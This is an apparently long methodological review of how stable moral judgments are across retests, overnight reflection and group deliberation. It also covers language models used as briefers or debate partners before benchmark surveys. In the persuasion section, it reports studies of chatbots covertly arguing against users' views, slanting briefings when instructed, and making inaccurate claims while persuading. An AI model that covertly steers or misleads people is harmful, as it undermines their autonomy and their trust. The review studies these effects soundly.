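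Careless clicking explains little of the switching on hard choices. After each choice in the second study, a window named the patient about to receive the kidney and had a "No, go back" button. People went back in fewer than 2% of trials. Some may have dismissed the window out of habit, but most people who switched seem to have meant both answers when they gave them. They also took longer over their unusual answers (11 to 14 seconds on average) than their usual ones (9 to 10 seconds). People switched more often when their other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority, so many of the switches were probably between options they found almost equally good.

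Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to see whether people kept the same priorities. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs of patients. For a simulated person who followed one rule perfectly, agreement was only 88.6%, because a single session has too few choices to determine the rule exactly. Models of different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, so people seemed to agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers. However, the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, which probably made strangers look more alike than single-session models would have.

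Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart. On the six repeated choices, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Their priorities also seemed to drift, since the models from two sessions were slightly less similar when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12).

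This instability made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their answers and their priorities than for people who were stable in both. For a language model trained on everyone's pooled choices, the difference was 5 points. A benchmark that scores models against one answer per person would have the same problem, because a low score might reflect unstable answers more than a poor model.

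### Sacrificial dilemmas and people who drop out

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. A week later, 288 people judged the same six dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma), and another 11% moved onto or off it. The ratings that crossed moved by 3.6 points on average, so few were small adjustments.

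Just over half the sample reversed at least one judgment, and most of those who did reversed only one, so a few erratic people did not cause this result. Judgments about sacrificial dilemmas do not seem unusually unstable either. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found them about as stable as answers to two general questionnaires on morality.

All these studies lost many of the people who started.

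| Study | Sessions | Started | Analysed | Needed for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 10 | 30 | 19 | Half the choices |
| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 10 | 82 | 52 | Half the choices |
| Keswani and colleagues | 5 | 1,410 | 404 | Three sessions |
| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | 3 | 461 | 241 | All three sessions |

Only 132 of the 1,410 people in the larger kidney study completed all five sessions. Some of the losses in the table come from failed attention checks, but many people stopped coming back. Those who stayed may have been more careful or more interested, in which case the published figures understate how often an ordinary respondent would change their answer. Short sessions seem to help retain people. The larger kidney study's sessions took about 22 minutes, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked mainly about six dilemmas,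 and 262 of the 288 people they invited to a third round completed it.

### A simple model of noise

Suppose each person has a stable view but reports it wrongly with probability e at each sitting, and that a mistake at one sitting does not affect the next. Two sittings disagree if exactly one of them is wrong, which can happen in two ways:

probability of disagreement = 2e(1 − e).

With three sittings, the majority answer is wrong if two reports are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

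probability that the majority is wrong = 3e²(1 − e) + e³.

| Wrong at each sitting (e) | Two sittings disagree | Majority of three is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 6% | 11% | 1% |
| 13% | 23% | 5% |
| 20% | 32% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the hard kidney choices, people departed from their usual answer about 13% of the time. Under the model, two sittings would then disagree 23% of the time, and asking three times would cut the error from 13% to 5%. The table also shows that the studies' headline figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. The 14% for sacrificial dilemmas is how often two sittings disagreed, which corresponds to an e of only about 7.5%.

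Random mistakes also pull a total towards an even split. If 80% of people really approve of an act and e is 0.13, measured approval is 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.13, or 72%. Averaging three sittings still gives 72%, since each one is distorted in the same way. Counting each person's majority answer gives 77%. Researchers can also estimate e from a retest and correct the total directly:

true share = (measured share − e) / (1 − 2e).

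Here that is (0.722 − 0.13) / 0.74, which recovers the 80%.

The correction depends on the model, which fails in several common situations. One is when some people are much steadier than others. If half the sample never misreports and the other half does so 26% of the time, the average is still 13%, but two sittings disagree only 19% of the time. The majority of three is also wrong for 8% of people instead of 5%, because extra sittings remove a smaller share of the errors of people who misreport often.

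People who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, and people who misread a case once may misread it the same way again. Either would make their answers look more stable than their views are. Changing names and layout helps reduce the effect of memory. So does a longer gap, but it also gives people more time to change their minds.

The model also assumes that each person has a view to misreport. Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose A one day and B the next while following a steady rule. For that person e is 50%, and the last row of the table shows that asking more often doesn't help. The "No, go back" result suggests that much of the instability on hard choices comes from indifference, since people who had misreported a clear view would presumably have used the button more.

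### Telling reconsideration from noise

Researchers need three sittings, not two, to tell whether a changed answer reflects a change of mind or a misreported view. The table below gives the expected answers of 1,000 people in two hypothetical cases. In the first, everyone has a stable view and misreports it 13% of the time. In the second, nobody misreports, but 226 people change their minds for good before the second sitting and another 226 before the third.

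| Pattern of answers | Noise only | Lasting change only |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer three times | 661 | 548 |
| First answer differs from the other two | 113 | 226 |
| Middle answer differs | 113 | 0 |
| Last answer differs | 113 | 226 |

In both cases, 23% of people change their answer from one sitting to the next. With noise alone, the odd answer out of the three is equally likely to come first, in the middle or last. People who have really changed their minds do not go back, so their middle answer is never the odd one out. Lasting changes also accumulate, so 45% of people answer differently in the first and third sittings, compared with 23% under noise alone. If more people change in one direction than the other, the total giving each answer also shifts, which noise alone would not cause.

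Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used their third round to look for lasting change and found little. People whose answers crossed the scale's midpoint from the first round to the second had about five times the odds of crossing it again in the third, compared with everyone else. Noise alone would produce roughly this pattern. In the noise-only case above, half of the people who changed once would change again, while 15% of everyone else would change.

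People's reports about themselves also suggest that most of the switching over those two weeks was wavering. About 16% said they had changed their mind about at least one dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, but these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changed answers. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking did not change their answers more. Some reconsideration may have gone unreported, since people are not always good at explaining their own judgments. Still, wavering is not surprising when nobody had given these people a new fact or argument to consider.

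A real change in people's views is more plausible in the kidney data. Keswani and colleagues found that the people with the most stable answers relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case their later answers would be the better labels. But the earlier answers would be better if people had grown tired and stopped reading the other features. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right. Researchers could test for fatigue by giving some people a long break before the last session, or by making that session much shorter. If those people went back to weighing more features, fatigue would be the more likely cause.

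### A night to think

A waiting period differs from a retest because people hear the question and know they are supposed to spend the time thinking about it before they answer. The wait is meant to improve the answer, whereas a retest measures how steady the answer is.

Economists have tested overnight waiting periods in surveys that ask what people would pay for something. The results concern hypothetical purchases, not moral judgments or policy opinions. *Giving stated preference respondents “time to think”* (Cook, Jeuland and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment that started this work, by Whittington and colleagues in Nigeria in 1992. Interviewers described a plan for better water supply, then asked half the respondents at once what they would pay and gave the other half a night to think first. Those given the night offered, on average, about 37% less for public taps and 32% less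 for private connections. A similar study of sanitation in the Philippines also found lower amounts, but one in Ghana found no consistent effect.

Cook, Whittington and colleagues (2007) surveyed 400 people in Hue, Vietnam, for *Reliability of Stated Preferences for Cholera and Typhoid Vaccines*. Each person received six cards offering a cholera vaccine, a typhoid vaccine or neither, at various prices. Half completed the cards during the interview and half kept them overnight. The overnight group spent an average of 37 minutes on the task, and about half of them discussed it with their husband or wife. Their median willingness to pay was about half that of the interview group. Slightly fewer of them contradicted themselves, for example by reversing a preference when the same choice came up again (14 of 200, compared with 22 of 200). When the interview group had a night to revise their answers,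 the number who contradicted themselves fell from 22 to 18.

By contrast, in most of the ordinary willingness-to-pay retests that the 2011 review covers, average amounts hardly changed over periods from two weeks to several years. So it seems to matter whether people have time to think before they first commit to an answer. The comparison is imperfect, though, because many of the retests were postal surveys, in which people could already take as long as they liked the first time.

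Much of the overnight effect probably has no counterpart in moral surveys. The 2011 review suggests that a night away frees people from the wish to please the interviewer and reminds them of other things they need to buy. But an online survey has no interviewer, and someone judging whether Maria should break her promise to her neighbour isn't asked to spend money. Among people given the night, those who thought for longer did not offer clearly different amounts, which also suggests that thinking was only part of the cause. The drop of a third in what people would pay for a water tap therefore does not show how far moral approval would move, or in which direction.

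A gain in certainty might carry over more easily to moral questions. In Kolkata, 86% of people who had a night to think were very certain whether they would buy a cholera vaccine, compared with 68% of those who answered at once. But there was no such difference for a typhoid vaccine.

Giving people a day to think does not necessarily make their answers more accurate. Tilley, Logar and Günther (2016), in *The effect of giving respondents time to think in a choice experiment*, asked 803 rural South African households what payment they would accept for bringing urine from a new type of toilet to a collection point, and gave 177 of them 24 hours to consider. The researchers then ran the scheme for real, which allowed them to check the answers in a way that is not possible with a moral survey. Both groups had named far less than it actually took to persuade people, and the group with time to think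 was further off.

None of these studies tested a waiting period on a moral question, but a trial would be simple. One group would read a case and answer at once. A second would read it, be told only that the survey will continue tomorrow, and answer then. A third would also answer the next day, but would be asked to think about the case overnight. The difference between the second and third groups' answers would be the effect of asking people to think. The first group could answer again the next day as a retest for comparison.

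### The first, last or majority answer, or the spread

When people answer the same question several times, someone has to decide which answer counts. Suppose three respondents each judge, on three days, whether Maria should tell her neighbour's children that their father has been falling.

| | Three answers | First | Last | Majority | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Tell, tell, don't tell | Tell | Don't tell | Tell | 67% tell |
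| Ben | Don't tell, tell, tell | Don't tell | Tell | Tell | 67% tell |
| Chloe | Tell, don't tell, tell | Tell | Tell | Tell | 67% tell |

The first answer is the easiest to defend on practical grounds because everyone who starts the survey gives one, so people who drop out later don't distort the label. But the first and last answers are the noisiest choices.

Using the last answer makes sense only if people have improved their view in the meantime, and after a plain retest there is little reason to believe they have. In the noise model, the last answer is wrong as often as the first, and it comes only from the people who stayed. The case for using it is stronger when people have had a briefing or a night to think in between, though the timing still matters. In the Dutch energy survey, people chose again after two months without the briefing in front of them, so their last answers may have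 been less informed than their first.

The majority answer is best if people have a settled view and sometimes misreport it. It handles real changes of mind badly, since Ana may have thought of a decisive reason on the third day, and the majority answer would then record a view she has given up. It also hides indecision, because Chloe gets the same label as someone who said "tell" three times.

The spread keeps that information by counting each of the three as two-thirds in favour of telling. Whether that is better depends on why the answers differ. If Chloe is torn, two-thirds describes her fairly. But if she holds a firm view and misread the question on the second day, the spread counts her mistake as part of her opinion. Across a whole sample, such mistakes leave the total too close to 50%.

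Another possibility is to show Chloe both of her answers at the end of the last session, in random order and without dates, and ask which one she stands by and why. She should also be able to say that she can't decide. Keswani and colleagues similarly suggest pointing out inconsistencies to people who keep switching. Some respondents will pick whichever answer looks better, but unlike a plain retest, the question makes them confront the conflict.

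Extra sessions raise the price of every label, so for most benchmarks they are worth running only on a sample of contested items. The builder could publish the share of people behind each majority answer, the average stability, and the share who could not decide. If 60% approve on an item and nearly everyone repeats their answer, the split reflects a real disagreement between people. If 60% approve but respondents often change their answers, there is little reason to give a model a lower score for choosing the less popular answer.

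## Language models as briefers and discussion partners before a survey

People who answer the same question again days later have usually heard nothing new in between. A language model can change that by explaining facts, asking about their reasons or raising objections, and it can adapt to each respondent. Unlike when a respondent secretly lets a chatbot answer, the researchers choose the model, write its instructions and keep the transcript, and the respondent still makes the judgment. But a model that helps people think can also sway their judgments, and a benchmark might then grade models on answers that a model helped to produce.

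### Three ways to use a model

A model can explain the facts to people, question them about their reasons, or argue against those reasons. Maria's elderly neighbour has made her promise not to tell his children about his falls. Her case can show how each kind of session might go.

Suppose the model acts as a briefer. Tom, an invented respondent, reads a short text that supporters of both answers have approved. He asks how dangerous a fall is at the neighbour's age, and the model rephrases the relevant sentence in simpler words. He also asks whether the children could force their father into a care home. The text doesn't cover this, so the model responds that there is no approved answer. Tom then judges the case by himself. The model could instead write a new briefing for each respondent, but no committee could check them all.

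Some evidence suggests that people like such help. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that gives voters information about politics. Participants gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they now understood the political landscape better. People who already liked AI reported learning more, so the ratings may partly reflect enthusiasm for AI. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured knowledge before and after conversations about policy issues in the United States and India, and concluded that people's engagement mattered more than the chatbot's explanations. Someone who only skims a long answer from the model may therefore learn little from it.

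A chatbot that asks questions leaves most of the thinking to the respondent. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, wrote instructions for such a chatbot. Theirs discussed policies, but it could discuss Maria's case just as well. If Tom writes that she should keep quiet because she gave her word, his main reason is clear, so the chatbot doesn't ask for more reasons on the same side. It asks what he knows about the neighbour's condition and what he is assuming. It then invites him to imagine how someone who would tell the children might argue, or raises one competing consideration itself. It must not praise or criticise his view, and it keeps each reply to two or three sentences. After five minutes it helps him sum up his thinking, and after seven he answers the survey question.

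Questioning can also produce a description of someone's values instead of a verdict. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), a language model interviews people about choices they have made and what they paid attention to, then writes a "values card" listing those considerations. If someone offers a political slogan, the model asks about a meaningful choice in their own life. Values cards could help researchers find reasons to include in a moral briefing, though they don't provide labels for items.

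A model acting as an opponent argues against whatever the respondent thinks. Tom first answers the question and explains his answer. The model replies that the neighbour's children may have to care for him after a bad fall, so the secret affects them too. Tom objects that the man can decide for himself, and the model responds. After three exchanges, Tom answers the question again. He has heard stronger objections than he would probably have thought of, but the model hasn't defended his original view. A fairer session would have the model argue both sides, in random order.

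### What reflective dialogues change

Li and colleagues compared their chatbot questioner with a static text in an experiment on policy opinions. They assigned each of 1,173 Americans to one of three proposals: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone read a neutral summary of their proposal and gave their opinion. They then spent seven minutes talking to the chatbot, writing about the same questions on their own, or watching an unrelated video. They all gave their opinion again, discussed the proposal online in groups of three for ten minutes, and gave their opinion a third time.

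| | Chatbot | Questions as text | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer on a 7-point scale before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against before the discussion | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement by the end, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The video group serves as a retest, and 17.4% of its members changed their answer without any help. Compared with that group, the chatbot raised the share who changed by about 13 percentage points and the text by about 6. By the end, people in all three groups had moved about equally far from their first answers. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people part of what the group discussion would have given them. That would support using a chatbot as a low-cost substitute, but these averages measure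 only how far people moved, not whether someone who changed their answer with the chatbot would have reached the same answer in a group.

People who wrote alone ended up with slightly more extreme positions than those who watched the video (0.14 standard deviations), even though the static text had asked them to consider how an opponent might argue. So asking for reasons on both sides, as a moral survey might, doesn't reliably prevent one-sided thinking. People who talked to the chatbot reported a slightly better understanding of opponents' reasons than people who wrote alone (0.17 standard deviations). Both results come from exploratory analyses.

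Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, studied moral judgments, but with only 30 people. Twenty-one judged whether a computer character picking apples behaved respectfully towards others, and nine decided whom a driverless car should endanger. Each person commented on a few examples. A language model then guessed which features they cared about, suggested others and asked for a response. The dialogues averaged about 16 minutes for the apple task and 18 for the car task. Everyone then labelled 50 new scenarios.

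Blair and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict these labels better when it had the dialogue. With it, the model was 68% accurate on respect and 65% on the car, compared with 59% and 53% for a version that had only the person's comments on examples. They conclude that reflection helps people express their values.

However, participants gave their labels after the dialogue, and several had changed their idea of respect in response to the system's suggestions. Eight of the 30 revised their comments. The model with access to the dialogue therefore had an advantage, because it was predicting labels that the dialogue may have shaped. A fairer test would also have it predict labels from people who had not yet talked to the system.

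Discussion platforms already use simpler prompts. *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model* (2024) describes a platform that shows a pop-up message to anyone who has been silent for three minutes. One version asks what someone who disagrees would say. The platform skips about 15% of these messages at random, which lets researchers measure their effect on participation. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Yeo and others in which such prompts made individuals' online contributions more deliberative. Neither result shows that the prompts bring anyone closer to a considered judgment.

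### Evidence on persuasion

The best-known early evidence that dialogue can have lasting effects concerns factual beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory explained it and gave their evidence, which GPT-4 Turbo answered point by point. Belief fell by about 20%, and the drop persisted two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

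Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later reported a similar effect in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others, which found that language models can convince people to believe conspiracy theories. So the same kind of conversation can lead people towards the truth or away from it. A fact-checker can tell which has happened when the subject is a conspiracy theory, but not when it is a moral question such as Maria's promise.

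In the largest experiments on political opinions, 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues with 76,977 people in Britain (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). A conversation with GPT-4o moved agreement by about 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, while a 200-word message by the same model moved it by about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

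The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Telling them to focus on facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points but made some of them less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Telling one model to invent information did not increase its effect, so the errors themselves may not be what persuades people.

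Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven mostly newer models on two policies with 19,145 people. Conversations raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Asking for facts and evidence no longer made the models more persuasive overall. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from about 17 to 20 points but cut GPT-5's from 20 to 11. A researcher can't assume that an instruction tested on one model will work the same way on its successor. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends this research from opinions to signing real petitions.

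Models have much less influence when they argue a position only if the topic comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever the conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, partly because 40% of this group never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. A moral survey is closer to the single conversation, because every respondent discusses the item.

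Velez and colleagues also paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had been told either to present social media more positively or to give a balanced account. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A model can therefore slant a briefing enough to change answers, even when the task looks like an ordinary request for information.

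### Telling reflection from persuasion

The clearest evidence comes from randomly assigning people to models with different instructions. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, each person discussed the dilemmas with one of two chatbots, with only two or three exchanges per dilemma, and judged each one again. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules and the other from overall well-being. Afterwards, the group that had talked to the rule-based chatbot was more inclined to follow rules than the other group, by 0.90 standard deviations, and gave less weight to well-being, by 0.98. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

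If a dialogue mainly helps people work out their own view, their answers should depend little on which model they talked to. The invented figures below show the share of people who think Maria should tell the children.

| | Mostly reflection | Mostly persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 40% | 40% |
| Model told to argue for telling | 54% | 60% |
| Model told to argue against telling | 51% | 25% |

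A researcher who tested only the model arguing for telling would see approval rise by 14 or 20 points and could not tell the two cases apart. Testing both models shows the difference, because the gap between them is 3 points in one case and 35 in the other. People in the second case may still have thought hard, but a label that changes so much with the model's instructions isn't a good record of their considered judgment.

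Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had absorbed the arguments, but it could also come from persuasion without much reflection, since openly persuasive political conversations also have some lasting effect. A better check is to give some respondents the model's verdict without reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) did this with the footbridge dilemma and found that advice without reasons also swayed people. If a verdict alone changes answers as much as a full dialogue, the reasons in the dialogue probably had little effect.

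Researchers can also check whether people move in both directions, but such movement doesn't rule out steering. If people on both sides move towards a supposedly neutral model's own answer, that suggests steering. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to make people judge an act more strictly if they had rated it below 5 on a 9-point scale of immorality, and more leniently if they had rated it above 5. Among 53 participants, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still present two weeks later, and participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that talked about non-moral matters.

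The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as an explanation for the change in ratings. But the comparison scenarios had an average starting rating of 5.4, which left little room for drift, so they can't show whether drift explains the change. Randomly choosing which way the chatbot pushed in each scenario would have avoided the problem.

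A shift in average opinion in one direction doesn't prove that a chatbot steered people. In Li and colleagues' experiment, average opinion moved about a third of a point against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements, and it moved the same way among people who had never talked to the chatbot. This is reassuring, but they measured opinion after the group discussion, which might have hidden an earlier influence from the chatbot.

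For a survey, the most useful test would randomly assign people to one of two neutral questioners, built on models that give opposite answers to an item. Researchers would then check whether people ended up closer to the answer of the model they talked to. As with rival briefings, they would need to pool results across many items.

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment identifies the effect of assigning someone to a kind of conversation, not the effect of what the two parties then say. A therapist and an internet troll will have very different conversations with the same chatbot. If people who heard more objections changed their minds more often, the objections may have persuaded them, or open-minded people may have invited more objections.

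### When models help to make the labels that grade them

The circularity problem is easiest to see with one item. Suppose 40% of people would say, without help, that Maria should tell the children. A model that also favours telling gives the minority answer, so a benchmark that scores against the majority marks it wrong. Now respondents talk to this model first, and a quarter of them simply adopt its view. The share who favour telling becomes

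0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 100% = 55%.

The model's answer now matches the majority's and counts as correct, although the model hasn't changed. If full deliberation would also produce 55%, the recovery ratio is 1, and the conversation looks like a perfect substitute for deliberation. If the model had opposed telling, the share would have fallen to 30% and the ratio would be −0.67. Testing many items would therefore expose the model's influence, unless it tends to favour the same answers as people who have deliberated.

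Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much this can inflate a score. They asked 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations by theme, a task that requires interpretation but not moral judgment. Some worked alone, and others saw a model's suggested labels. The researchers then graded the models on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the labels people chose and adds fewer others.

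| Labels used for grading | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People working alone | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| People who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

People who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster, and telling them the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect. A reflective dialogue may have less influence than a ready-made label, because a neutral questioner doesn't announce an answer. People who talk to a model may also come to agree with it because it raised a good point they had missed, in which case the higher score would be deserved. We can't tell from agreement alone which explanation is right.

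Using one company's model for the dialogue and grading only other companies' models removes the most direct advantage, but models often resemble one another more than they resemble people. Llama scored 0.44 when Schroeder and colleagues graded it against labels from people working alone, and 0.62 when they graded it against GPT-4's labels. Influence from one company's model could therefore also raise the scores of its competitors' models.

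Researchers could have people talk to models that argue for opposite answers and average the results. This works only if both sides are equally persuasive, and Chen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved people by 26 percentage points when it argued for the two policies but by 12 when it argued against them. The two groups of people differed, so the model may not have caused the gap, but an average would have leaned towards support whatever the cause.

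A stricter option is to limit the model to asking questions from a fixed list and repeating facts from an approved briefing. Researchers can then check the transcripts for praise, hints and unapproved claims. But questions can steer people just as a one-sided list of reasons can, for example if the model asks Tom about the next fall but not about the promise. And if the questions are completely fixed, the model may lose most of its advantage over a static text.

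Warnings are easy to add, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short one shown before the conversation offers some protection. But a warning may not always be enough. Teng and colleagues cite a study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes despite one. A warning may also make people dismiss good arguments. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it is politically biased. The chatbot in that experiment was defending the consensus view of academic economists, so people who resisted it were not necessarily thinking more clearly.

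The most dependable safeguard is to have a random group answer each item, or at least a sample of items, without contact with a model. The benchmark can then publish two scores for every model, one against the unaided answers and one against the answers given after a dialogue. If a model scores much higher on the second, researchers should be suspicious of that score until they have compared the dialogue answers with those of people who deliberated about the same items without AI.

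## Informed surveys compared directly with group deliberation

Few researchers have put the same question to both informed survey respondents and people who deliberate, and most who did asked about policy. The main exception is a randomised trial on an ethical question, whether to enrol people with dementia in medical research.

### Thinking alone and arguing with others

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2000 that much of deliberation happens inside a person's head, which he called "deliberation within". Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues explain in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation* (2023) that, in his view, talking to other people is useful because it prompts thinking. Someone who can imagine how others see an issue may therefore not need to meet them. If Goodin is right, a good briefing and some encouragement to reflect should produce most of the change that group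 deliberation does.

Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore are less hopeful about solitary thought. According to the argumentative theory of reasoning, people evolved reasoning to argue with others, so they are good at finding support for their own side. In a group that disagrees, this bias does little harm, because other members supply the missing reasons and each person has to answer objections or give way. Someone thinking alone has no one to raise objections. The theory fits the experiment by Li and colleagues in which people who wrote about a policy alone ended up with slightly more extreme positions.

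### A trial about research on people with dementia

People with Alzheimer's disease often can't consent to medical research, so a relative usually decides for them. *How Important Is 'Accuracy' of Surrogate Decision-Making for Research Participation?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of what people aged 50 and over thought about this. The researchers recruited 503 people living near Ann Arbor, Michigan, and randomly assigned 212 to a day of deliberation, 141 to an information group and 150 to a control group that only answered surveys. Everyone answered the same questions three times, about a month before the deliberation, around the day itself and a month later.

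The deliberators heard two 45-minute talks. One covered the disease and how researchers study it. The other covered notorious abuses of research subjects, the unsettled rules on consent, and the arguments for and against letting relatives decide. The deliberators also questioned the speakers and had three moderated discussions in groups of five to seven. The information group received the slides from both talks by post, with notes.

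Respondents considered four hypothetical studies: a diagnostic test that required a lumbar puncture, a drug trial, a vaccine trial and an early trial of gene transfer by brain surgery. They said whether they would want to take part if they could no longer decide for themselves, how far a relative could overrule that wish, and whether they would enrol a loved one. The last question is the most clearly moral, because it involves exposing someone else to risk. The table shows how much each treatment raised willingness to enrol a loved one on a four-point scale, compared with the control group. The recovery ratio is the slides' effect divided by the effect of deliberation.

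| | Deliberation | Slides | Recovery ratio | Deliberation, a month later | Slides, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumbar puncture | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Drug trial | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Vaccine trial | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.21 | −0.06 |
| Gene transfer | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.32 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

The ratios for single scenarios are very imprecise. The 1.32 for gene transfer, for example, comes from two effects that could easily be equal. Pooling the four scenarios gives a ratio of 0.50 around the day of the event and −0.05 a month later. By then the effect of the slides had disappeared, while the deliberators had kept about two-thirds of their shift. Over the same month, the pooled ratio fell from 0.23 to −0.20 on the question about taking part oneself, and from 0.44 to −0.14 on letting a relative overrule one's wishes. Even the pooled figures are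 uncertain, because the same few hundred people judged all four scenarios.

These are the most relevant ratios available for moral labels, but the trial's design put the slides at a disadvantage. They arrived in the same envelope as the second survey, so some people may have answered before reading them, and nobody checked whether people read them at all. The slides were also made to accompany a talk, which makes them a poor substitute for a text written to be read. Every respondent, including the control group, had already read a short introduction to the disease and the ethical dilemma, so the slides had less to add.

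The analysis also made the slides look better than they were. A quarter of the people assigned to deliberate never came, and Kim and colleagues rightly kept them in the deliberation group to preserve the random assignment. If the absentees didn't change their views, the effect of deliberation on those who attended was about a third larger than the table shows, and the first pooled ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.38.

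The trial also can't show that discussion caused the difference, because the deliberators heard experts in person and could question them. Willingness to enrol a loved one rose in every scenario, and Kim and colleagues accept that the experts may have subtly influenced people. If the speakers conveyed some enthusiasm for research, a survey that didn't convey it wouldn't necessarily be worse.

A benchmark builder might care more about the order of the items than about the size of each shift. Before the event, 92% of respondents were willing to join the drug trial themselves, 84% the lumbar puncture study, 55% the vaccine trial and 48% the gene-transfer trial. Deliberation raised willingness by similar amounts in all four, so the order probably stayed the same, and a raw survey would have been enough to find it. Predicting which items deliberation would move most is harder, and the slides'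 effects were a poor guide. For enrolling a loved one, deliberation had its largest effect on the lumbar puncture study and its smallest on gene transfer, where the slides had their largest effect. With only four scenarios, this mismatch could be chance.

All three questions are about what people would do or allow in their own families. In the same trial, the researchers also asked whether society should let families make these decisions, which is closer to a typical benchmark item. They reported the effect of deliberation on that question in a separate 2011 article.

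### Information alone on policy questions

In an Irish study, information without discussion had little effect on average opinion (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012, *Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change*). Over a weekend in 2011, 100 people discussed political reform and how to close the government's budget deficit. Another 101 people received the same papers on the deficit but did not attend, and a control group only answered the survey twice.

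Among the deliberators, opposition to a property tax fell from 58% to 40%, and support for water charges rose from 62% to almost 85%. Neither changed significantly in the information group. Opposition to selling state assets rose from 49% to 91% among the deliberators but fell by about four points in the other two groups.

When people were asked whether to concentrate on cutting spending or raising taxes, support for cuts rose in all three groups.

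| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| Information only | 61% | 66% | +5 |
| Control | 63% | 68% | +5 |

Without the control group, the recovery ratio for the papers would appear to be 0.63. Subtracting the control group's five-point shift leaves a shift of three points for deliberation and none for information, so the ratio is zero.

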